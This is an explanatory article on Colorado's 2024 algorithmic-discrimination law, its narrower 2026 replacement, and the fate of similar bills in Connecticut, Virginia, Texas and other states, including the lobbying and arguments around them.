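# Colorado-style algorithmic-discrimination bills in US states, 2024–2025

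## Colorado's 2024 law and the 2026 law that replaced it

On 17 May 2024 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), the first broad law in any US state on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required companies that built or used such systems to guard against discrimination, keep records of how they did so, and explain decisions to anyone a system had helped to turn down. The law never took effect in practice. Legislators postponed it, a lawsuit followed, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 26-189), which is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers in other states had meanwhile introduced bills modelled on the 2024 law, which itself drew heavily on an earlier Connecticut draft, so the 2024 text is still the best starting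 point for understanding those bills.

Laws of this kind are "use-based", meaning that their duties depend on the decision a system is used for, regardless of its size or computing power. Such a law covers a small scoring model that ranks prospective tenants but not a huge language model that drafts restaurant menus. The European Union's AI Act, to which EU governments gave final approval four days after Polis signed SB 24-205, sorts many systems the same way. Both laws use the terms "high-risk" and "deployer" and make an exception for a "narrow procedural task", though the EU act calls the company that builds a system a "provider" and Colorado's law calls it a "developer". Unlike SB 24-205, the EU act also imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that took very large amounts of computing power to train.

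### What the 2024 law covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination", its central term, as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of a protected trait. Protected traits included race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. The word "impact" covered disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm that a practice does to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias, the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and anything done by or for a private club that was not in fact open to the public.

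A "consequential decision" was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A "high-risk AI system" was one that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. Nobody had to show that it did alter the outcome, and a recommendation that a human manager was free to ignore could qualify.

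The drafters also exempted many everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and firewalls, unless the technology makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A system already had to meet that test to count as high-risk, so the list did more to reassure people than to narrow the law.

The 2024 law imposed duties on developers, the companies that build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems to make decisions about people. Deployers could include employers, landlords and lenders.

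### The duties, in order

Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect the public from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty covered only the uses it had intended and contracted for. If the state attorney general sued, the court was to presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the law's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had added. The state could rebut that presumption and still win against a company that had met them.

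Developers had to hand their customers a good deal of that paperwork:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones;
- summaries of the training data, and of how the developer had checked that data for bias;
- the system's known limits, including risks of discrimination;
- an account of how the developer had tested the system before selling it, and how a person should monitor it in use.

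They also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they sold. Trade secrets were exempt.

A deployer had to run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment was a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. The deployer also had to check every year that no system was causing algorithmic discrimination. A contractor could do both the assessment and the annual check.

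Deployers had to tell people before a decision that a high-risk system would play a part in it. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give that person the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the system had contributed, what data it had processed, and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

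A deployer had 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers faced a lower threshold. They had to notify both the attorney general and their known customers within 90 days after their own testing showed that a system was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination, or after a customer sent them a credible report of it.

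Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website disclosures, but only if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had given them. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices, offer appeals and report to the state. Insurers and banks under comparable supervision were treated as compliant.

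Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Individuals could not sue under it, but they kept any claims they had under older discrimination law. A violation was an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which carries civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had an affirmative defense if it could prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework.

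### A hiring tool under the 2024 law

Suppose an employer with 300 staff buys a screening tool from a vendor. The tool scores each application, and only those above a cut-off reach a recruiter. If 200 of 400 applicants from one ethnic group pass (50%) and 60 of 200 from another pass (30%), the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such gaps. They generally treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The tool fails this test because 60 people from the second group passed, and 80 would have had to. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because with 600 applicants it is more than four standard errors wide.

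These figures do not establish whether the employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, an employer can defend its screening against such figures by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they point to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt. SB 24-205 did not prohibit any particular ratio. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so whether a disparity was illegal depended on Title VII, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and how courts applied them.

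The 2024 law would have added occasions for someone to notice the 0.6. The vendor would have had to describe its bias testing before the sale, and the employer would have had to analyze the risk of discrimination in its impact assessment and check again each year. Neither would have had an express duty to compute pass rates by group, but an employer that held the figures and never looked at them would have struggled to show reasonable care.

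The employer had to report only if it discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful by definition. This made the duty weaker than it first appears, because an employer with a plausible business-necessity argument could have told itself that it had discovered none. The vendor had less room to avoid reporting because its duty had a "reasonably likely" threshold.

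All 340 rejected applicants, from both groups, would have received reasons, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal. An employer with 40 staff that met the other conditions would still have had to provide these, but would not have had to write an impact assessment or carry out a yearly check.

### From second thoughts to repeal

Polis signed the 2024 bill with reservations. Within a month, in June 2024, he sent businesses a joint letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promising to revise it. They said they would work to narrow the definition of covered systems, place more of the burden on developers than on small companies that only use AI, and shift from advance disclosure toward enforcement after the fact.

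The legislature took two years to replace the 2024 law. In the last days of the 2025 session, Rodriguez introduced a revision, SB 25-318, which would have removed the duty of reasonable care and made many other changes. It satisfied too few people, and a committee shelved it within about a week. In a special session that August, legislators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers, and settled for moving the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

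Polis then convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. In March, its proposed bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), called for repealing and replacing the 2024 provisions. The legislature did so in May under nearly the same title. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court had already blocked enforcement of the old law with a temporary restraining order on 27 April, while a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI was pending.

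Some accounts nonetheless describe the 2024 law as taking effect on schedule. On 8 June 2026, more than three weeks after Polis had signed the replacement, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) said that the first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away. The new act's drafting may have contributed to the mistake. Its clause repealing the old provisions takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on paper the 2024 duties still had a start date of 30 June. No enforcement followed. In addition to the court order, Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

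### The same tool under SB 26-189

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the category of "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law's duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the 2024 wording, it was enough that the output could affect the outcome. The list of consequential decisions is much the same but no longer includes legal services.

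Both tests cover the screening tool because it determines which applications a recruiter sees. The duties of its vendor and the employer differ greatly between the two laws.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Vendor and employer | None |
| Vendor's documents | Uses, limits, training data, bias testing and mitigation | Uses, known limits and risks, categories of training data, instructions; notice of material updates |
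| Risk program, impact assessment, yearly check | Employer | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to each applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Principal reasons, correction, appeal | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role; correction and human review on request |
| Report of discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | None |
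| Small deployers | Partly exempt below 50 employees | No exemption by size |
| Chance to cure | Affirmative defense, for the company to prove | Usually 60 days after a notice of violation, until 2030 |
| Contracts and fault | No provision | Fault divided between vendor and employer; some indemnity clauses void |

The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* counts the risk programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the old law. Those requirements would have revealed the 0.6 figure, which the new law doesn't require anyone to look for. The 340 rejected applicants each learn something about their own case but not the pass rates. Unless the employer checks voluntarily, the gap will surface only if an applicant sues or an agency investigates.

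The 2026 law weakens some of the rights it keeps. Employers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the old test was technical feasibility, so an employer facing hundreds of requests could argue that review would cost too much. But the standard for the review itself is stricter. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. An applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not the score that the tool computed from it.

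The 2026 law is firmer in one respect. It explicitly states that if a rejected applicant sues under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, both the employer and the vendor may be liable, with fault allocated according to each one's share. The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for. The law also voids indemnity clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients that this change requires an immediate review of their contracts with AI vendors. The 2025 talks had broken down over this question of liability.

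Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as before. The legislature gave the attorney general's Department of Law $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an additional employee's time.

### The attorney general's rules

Much of the new law's practical effect depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was published on 11 August and would restore some of what the legislature had removed. The 2026 act requires only a description of the decision and of the tool's role in it. The draft would also require a deployer to give the principal reasons in specific terms, such as credit score or length of employment. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.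 If a score contributed to the decision, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, which is similar to the hiring case above, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated system produced a score and that this score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores.

The department also proposed two competing tests of when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned employers that the choice between them would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

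According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, the interim draft of 6 October presumes material influence whenever an output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. A deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

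The Chamber preferred this test to the alternative but objected that the "consistent with the outcome" element confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads the whole file and happens to agree with the software would indeed trigger the presumption, even though the statute requires that the output affect the outcome. But the employer knows how its recruiter reached the decision, and the rejected applicant has almost no way to find out. Without some presumption, an employer could avoid the law for most tools by saying that a person had looked at the result.

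Crenshaw also objects to the cost and timing of the rules. The interim draft would make deployers identify their data sources by name, including individual data brokers, while the act refers only to "types, categories, and sources". It would also treat a tool's final score as personal data that an applicant may demand to see, which the Chamber fears would let people reverse-engineer the model. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints about the timetable from technology, banking and other business groups on 26 October, the day of the public hearing.

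The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked instead for stronger rules, though they called the proposals a positive step. At the hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The three groups had urged the department in July to close loopholes in the act itself.

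News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no final rules. The enacted text sets 1 January 2027 as the date for both the attorney general's final rules and the law's start. It does not make the start conditional on the rules being finished in time, although Davis Polk says the start depends on that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identifies the xAI lawsuit as a different threat to the start date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still telling privacy professionals to prepare for 1 January, when California's rules on automated decisions also take effect.

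## How the bill spread to other states, and what became of it

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, wrote the bill that Colorado adapted. He also started the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, where lawmakers discussed how to regulate AI. Maroney first mentioned his plan for the group in May 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. By October 2024 it had over 200 members from more than 45 states. The group grew out of earlier work on state privacy laws, when technology companies had complained about facing different rules in each state. Maroney wanted legislatures to agree early on common concepts and definitions, then fit the rest of each bill to local needs.

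The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded mostly by companies, convened the group. Maroney chaired the group's steering committee, which was made up of seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and an official of California's privacy agency (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The committee chose the topics for the sessions, which alternated between ones with outside experts and closed ones for lawmakers and staff. Participants agreed not to reveal who had said what.

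On 12 December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). They promised draft model bills by early January, in time for the 2025 sessions, but said a model written by some members would not commit the others. The signers shared three principles: strong privacy law, a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about one's life, and human oversight of important systems. They did not list impact assessments or a duty of reasonable care, both central to Colorado's law. Disclosure of AI use had the firmest bipartisan support, and little else survived in Connecticut.

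### The dispute over the group's convener

Early in 2025, opponents began to argue that the Forum was steering the bills. UnHerd made this argument in January, with Texas as its main example. In February the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wrote for Fox News that the Forum was "busy drafting state bills" to carry on the Biden administration's agenda. He counted nearly $5 million in federal money committed to the Forum over three budget years.

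The policy writer Dean Ball gave more detailed evidence that month in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. Ball wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill of this kind, and that the bills often used identical language. Legislators had publicly thanked the Forum's staff for their help. Ball also compared Virginia's exemptions with those in the EU's AI Act. Both texts use nearly the same words to exempt systems meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, spot patterns in past decisions, or prepare an assessment.

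The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied on 25 February that over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, that no grant had paid for the working group, and that the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill. The bill's sponsor had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Polonetsky also announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group, to keep "misperceptions" about it from damaging the Forum's other work. On 7 April Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee (as of 2025), demanded records of the Forum's grants and of its dealings with the working group. Cruz also pointed out that the Forum had retitled an old press release to remove a reference to President Biden's executive order on AI.

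Much of the wording the bills share can be traced to Connecticut. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont 2024), a report by the Forum's own staff, traced the phrase "substantial factor" to Maroney's 2024 bill, from which Colorado took it. The report also said that the Forum had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". That is more than the "purely" administrative support that Maroney described to reporters, and Cruz's letter cites written comments on the bill that the Forum sent to Connecticut's legislature. These are signs that the Forum gave advice, but none of these critics produced a bill that it had drafted. Ball had written in an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *California, Hold My Beer*, that a "sophisticated organization" drafted the core of the Texas bill. By February, Ball thought it was impossible to say who had led the effort, but still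 doubted that the Forum had been entirely neutral.

Maroney said in April that the group was "on pause" and would continue with a new convener, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). Members carried on by themselves in the meantime, and in May they were preparing a letter against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. At the start of July, legislators from Texas, Maryland and Vermont were planning another meeting but had not yet settled the group's formal structure, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

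That September, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a similar venue, the State AI Policy Forum, with a steering committee of legislators to guide its choice of topics. In *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), the forum's founder described its purpose as "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* treated it as a new group rather than the old one under a new host.

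### Connecticut's three attempts

Maroney's Senate Bill 2 reached the Connecticut Senate floor on 24 April 2024, about three weeks before Polis signed Colorado's law. It would have required developers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination from July 2025. Democrats passed it 24–12 on a party-line vote (Connecticut Public, *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*). Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had dropped its opposition and become neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed it.

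Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, thought the bill was premature and risky for a state trying to attract technology companies. He preferred to leave the subject to Congress or to several states acting together, although Maroney was already chairing a multistate group. The House speaker was willing to hold a vote unless the governor's office said outright that Lamont would veto the bill. The office made that threat, and the House never voted on the bill.

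According to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025), Maroney returned in 2025 with a new SB 2, promising to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill". The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text that left committee in April, kept the duty of reasonable care, the developer's documents and the impact assessments. It also extended that duty to "integrators", companies that build someone else's AI system into their own product.

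In other respects, the committee text was less strict than Colorado's law. It required developers to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 people. An output counted as a substantial factor only if it altered the outcome, while Colorado's law also counted outputs that could alter it. The bill also excluded outputs if a person had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. An employer whose recruiters adjusted the software's rankings could have argued that the bill did not apply.

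These concessions did not win over Governor Lamont, who argued that existing discrimination law already applied to AI and warned of a "patchwork quilt" of state rules. On the day of the Senate vote in May, Maroney announced a rewrite that replaced the main duties with incentives. Under the amendment on file with the Connecticut General Assembly, no company had to run a risk program or complete an impact assessment. A company that did so, or that fully complied with a recognized standard such as NIST's framework, would be protected from punitive damages in a discrimination lawsuit unless it had been grossly negligent or worse. The duty to notify people remained mandatory.

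Even the incentives lasted less than a day. Maroney removed both sections on algorithmic discrimination hours before the late-night vote to gain Republican support, as Pluribus News reported in *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The bill the Senate passed still required companies to tell consumers when they were using AI to make a consequential decision about them. It also made it a crime to spread AI-generated intimate images without consent, and it funded job training. The next day Maroney regretted not having won enough allies to pass what he called "the important parts of the bill". Lamont threatened another veto, and the House again did not vote on the bill. Maroney did get some housing protections into an update of the state's privacy law that year.

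In 2026 Maroney worked with the governor's office from the start and dropped the general framework. The new bill, SB 5, passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17. Lamont signed it on 27 May, two weeks after Colorado replaced its own law. It is now Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Much of it covers other subjects, including companion chatbots, warning labels on social media, and protection for employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks.

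The act's rules on automated decisions cover only employment. Employers must tell workers and applicants when a system deployed on or after 1 October 2027 makes a decision about them or is a substantial factor in one. Only the attorney general can enforce this requirement, and an employer cannot use its reliance on AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Holland & Knight notes that the act does not require risk assessments or address "algorithmic discrimination".

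An earlier version would have required employers to give a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision. Maroney told reporters that the section was removed at the governor's request, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. Under the act, rejected applicants in Connecticut will therefore learn that software played a part in the decision but not why they were rejected, which is less than applicants get under even Colorado's narrower 2026 law.

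Business groups opposed even this bill. NetChoice, a technology trade association, advised Connecticut to wait for a federal framework, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the bill overly broad. Maroney described the bill as "a start." He now co-chairs a legislative working group on AI that first met around the beginning of September 2026.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia came closest to adopting Colorado's model intact. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat on the multistate steering committee, introduced a similar bill, HB 747, in 2024, but it did not pass. In 2025 Maldonado introduced HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, which the legislature passed on 20 February.

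The bill kept Colorado's main requirements: a duty of care, developer documentation, a risk management program and impact assessments. Davis Polk told clients that observers nonetheless saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. It had exemptions for banks, insurers and health care entities already subject to other regulation, and it presumed that developers who followed NIST's framework were in compliance.

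Virginia's bill also defined high-risk systems more narrowly. It covered only systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one, while Colorado's definition covered any system that did so in use. If an employer asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, Colorado's definition would have covered the chatbot in that use, but in Virginia the employer could have argued that nobody had specifically intended it for hiring.

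Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He wrote that it "risks turning back the clock on Virginia's economic growth" and that its "rigid framework" did not allow for how fast AI was changing. He argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, and that the bill's costs would fall hardest on small firms without large compliance departments.

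The complaint about small firms was justified, because HB 2094 had no general exemption for small businesses, while Colorado had partly exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees. Youngkin's appeal to existing law would have applied to any bill modeled on Colorado's, and Lamont, a Democrat, was making the same argument.

### Texas keeps the subject and changes the test

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, had written Texas's privacy law. In late 2024 he circulated a draft of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), then filed it as HB 1709 on 23 December. Like Colorado's law, the draft defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" and imposed separate duties on developers and deployers.

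The Texas draft went further than Colorado's law. It added criminal sentencing, food, water, electricity and transportation to the list of consequential decisions. Deployers would have had to repeat their impact assessments twice a year instead of once. A new Texas AI Council would have had the power to make binding rules, including standards for "ethical" development of AI.

The draft also prohibited some systems outright, including any "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent. Language models can infer emotions from ordinary text, so Ball argued that the draft would have accidentally banned OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the leading models. Fortune (2025) reported the same warning from critics after Capriglione filed the bill.

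On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed a substantially revised bill, HB 149, which became law that year and took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described his original bill as "much stricter", a cross between Colorado's law and the EU's. HB 149 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

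The screening tool's gap in pass rates, 50% for one group and 30% for another, would not put the employer in breach of HB 149 unless someone could show that the employer meant to disadvantage the second group. An applicant could still sue under federal employment law. But under Colorado's duty of reasonable care, an employer that never checked pass rates took a legal risk, and a test of intent removes most of that risk. An employer that checks, finds a gap and keeps using the tool may even create evidence against itself.

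### How many bills there were, and where they ended

California was working on legislation about automated decisions before Colorado. A 2023 bill, AB 331, covered decisions in which AI was a "controlling factor" but did not define the term. Its 2024 successor, AB 2930, covered more kinds of decisions than Colorado's law, including those about utilities, adoption, parole and voting. Neither bill became law.

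The California Privacy Protection Agency pursued a version through its own rulemaking, which did not need another vote in the legislature. An early draft covered technology that "facilitates" human decisions, and the agency later narrowed this to "substantially" facilitates. Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* noted that the agency also had a seat on the multistate steering committee, and argued that the bills from the committee's members differed enough to create the patchwork they were supposed to prevent. The definitions support that criticism. By spring 2025, the same hiring software could be "high-risk" in one state but not in another. Colorado's definition depended on what the software was able to change, the one in Connecticut's committee bill on what it did change, and Virginia's on what it was specifically intended to do.

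In February 2025 MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 10 states with bills like Colorado's, which put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. These were among 683 AI bills of every kind in 47 states. Ball also listed 10 states that month: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. The California and Iowa bills did not yet have numbers. Nebraska's LB 642 followed Colorado closely, while New Mexico's HB 60 added a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue.

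Both counts date from early in the legislative year and include bills that had little chance of passing. Of the ten states on Ball's list, only Texas enacted its bill in 2025, after removing the features that had put it there. Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, found the same shift nationwide that year, from sweeping frameworks toward narrower laws based on transparency.

| State | Bill | Core duty | Fate |
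|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 24-205 (2024) | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice and appeal | Enacted; replaced in May 2026 before any enforcement |
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2024) | Reasonable care | Passed Senate; no House vote |
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2025) | Reasonable care in committee; only notice when the Senate passed it | No House vote |
| Connecticut | SB 5 (2026) | Notice to workers and job applicants | Enacted; job rules start October 2027 |
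| Virginia | HB 2094 (2025) | Duty of care, impact assessments | Vetoed 24 March 2025 |
| Texas | HB 1709 (filed 2024) | Duties on Colorado's pattern, with a new regulator | Gave way to HB 149 |
| Texas | HB 149 (2025) | No intentional discrimination | In force since January 2026 |
| California | AB 2930 (2024) | Impact assessments and notice | Not enacted |
| Nebraska | LB 642 (2025) | Duties on Colorado's pattern | Not enacted in 2025 |
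| New Mexico | HB 60 (2025) | Duties on Colorado's pattern, plus a private right of action | Not enacted in 2025 |

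## What supporters and critics argued, and the evidence

Supporters of the bills built their case on the fact that a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether software played a part in the decision. EPIC, a privacy organization, argued in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) that Connecticut residents had no way of knowing whether a company was using AI to decide about their job, home or medical care. Even residents who did know, it said, had no right to learn what personal data the system had processed or how far the company had relied on it. Without that information, people can hardly correct a wrong record or contest the result, and they may never suspect discrimination.

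EPIC cited a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 US adults, in which 72% said they would be uncomfortable with AI having a role in a job interview and 91% said they would want a way to correct wrong data behind a decision. The survey measures demand for such rights, not how often the systems cause harm.

The sponsors presented their bills as modest. Robert Rodriguez told the Colorado Senate that SB 24-205 had started with a much broader scope and that "high-risk discrimination" was its core, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. In Virginia, Governor Youngkin already had an AI task force, but Maldonado, the bill's sponsor, wanted rules "that don't expire depending on who's in office", the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) reported. Matt Scherer, who works on workers' rights at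 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, disliked several of Colorado's exemptions but told The Colorado Sun that the bill was "as good as I could hope for".

### Complaints that the bills were too weak

Many of the same groups thought the sponsors had conceded too much. Civil rights law generally forbids employers and landlords to discriminate, even if they took care to avoid it. Connecticut's 2025 bill, like Colorado's law, required only reasonable care and presumed that any company had taken such care if it met the bill's other requirements. EPIC objected that this treated discrimination by software as less harmful than other discrimination. It asked legislators to replace the duty of care with an outright ban on discrimination and to delete the presumption, because most of the other requirements concerned documentation.

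EPIC also wanted a private right of action. It argued that attorneys general have small staffs, and that a company that knows this may gamble that it will never face a case. Colorado budgeted for two-fifths of one employee to enforce its 2026 law, which gives the argument some support.

Scherer pointed out in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* that the bills let a company assess its own system instead of having an outsider audit it. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer added in the same article that most people expect to be able to sue if an employer discriminates against them.

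EPIC also worried about exemptions. A company could call résumé screening a "narrow procedural task" and conclude that the Connecticut bill did not apply. EPIC supported that bill while asking for changes, but it testified against Virginia's (EPIC, *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes*, 2025). It objected to the Virginia bill's exemptions for insurance and health care, among other things (Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). By the time the bill reached Governor Youngkin, both EPIC and the technology lobby had criticized it.

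### Software companies that wanted a narrower law

Some large business-software companies accepted regulation and tried to shape it. The most active was Workday, which sells human resources software. Laufer (2024), a Workday policy manager, told state legislators in the presentation *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* that the company handles nearly a quarter of US job applications. Laufer recommended that states regulate only consequential decisions, rely mainly on impact assessments, and use common definitions.

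Laufer also argued for dividing duties by what each company can see. A developer knows how it designed and trained a tool but cannot see the customer's data or settings. The deployer makes the hiring decision and deals with the applicant. On this view, the developer should inform its customers, and the deployer should notify the applicants.

BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, drafted a similar approach in a markup of SB 24-205 that the Colorado General Assembly posted. The markup kept the duty of reasonable care, the risk program and the yearly impact assessment, but it counted a system as high-risk only if a company had designed or modified it "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision. Under that definition, the vendor of a tool that scores job applicants could argue that the tool is not high-risk because it was designed to advise recruiters, who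 make the decisions themselves. The markup also removed the developer's duty to report likely discrimination to the attorney general. Companies that modified or deployed a system would be responsible only for risks they introduced and for information they held.

In early 2024 The Record obtained a confidential draft of Workday's model bill and found very similar language in bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Maroney confirmed that Workday executives had sent him the model bill and that he had considered its ideas. A Workday executive also presented the company's views to his multistate working group on 1 March. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island.

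The most disputed phrase in the model limited the law to tools that a company had built, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Scherer called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because no employer would admit to letting software control its hiring. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by software from those in which an informed person stays in charge and accountable.

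After Colorado acted, Scherer said that its law "basically has its origins" in an HR technology company's model. Workday told The Colorado Sun that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut but not in Colorado. Both statements can be true, since Colorado adapted Connecticut's text. But Colorado dropped the "controlling factor" limit, and its law covered any output capable of altering a decision. Workday therefore influenced the early drafts but did not determine the result. Pluribus News reported that in 2024 Workday moved from endorsing California's AB 2930 to "support if amended" because of changes legislators had made to the bill.

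### Opponents of any such law

Chambers of commerce, startups and free-market institutes wanted legislators to identify gaps in existing law before adding to it. Ten days before Polis signed SB 24-205, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto it, objecting that nobody had comprehensively analyzed those gaps. The Chamber also said that nearly a quarter of small businesses were already using AI, and that others were hesitating to use it because they feared legal trouble. New compliance rules could therefore deprive small firms of tools that help them compete with large ones.

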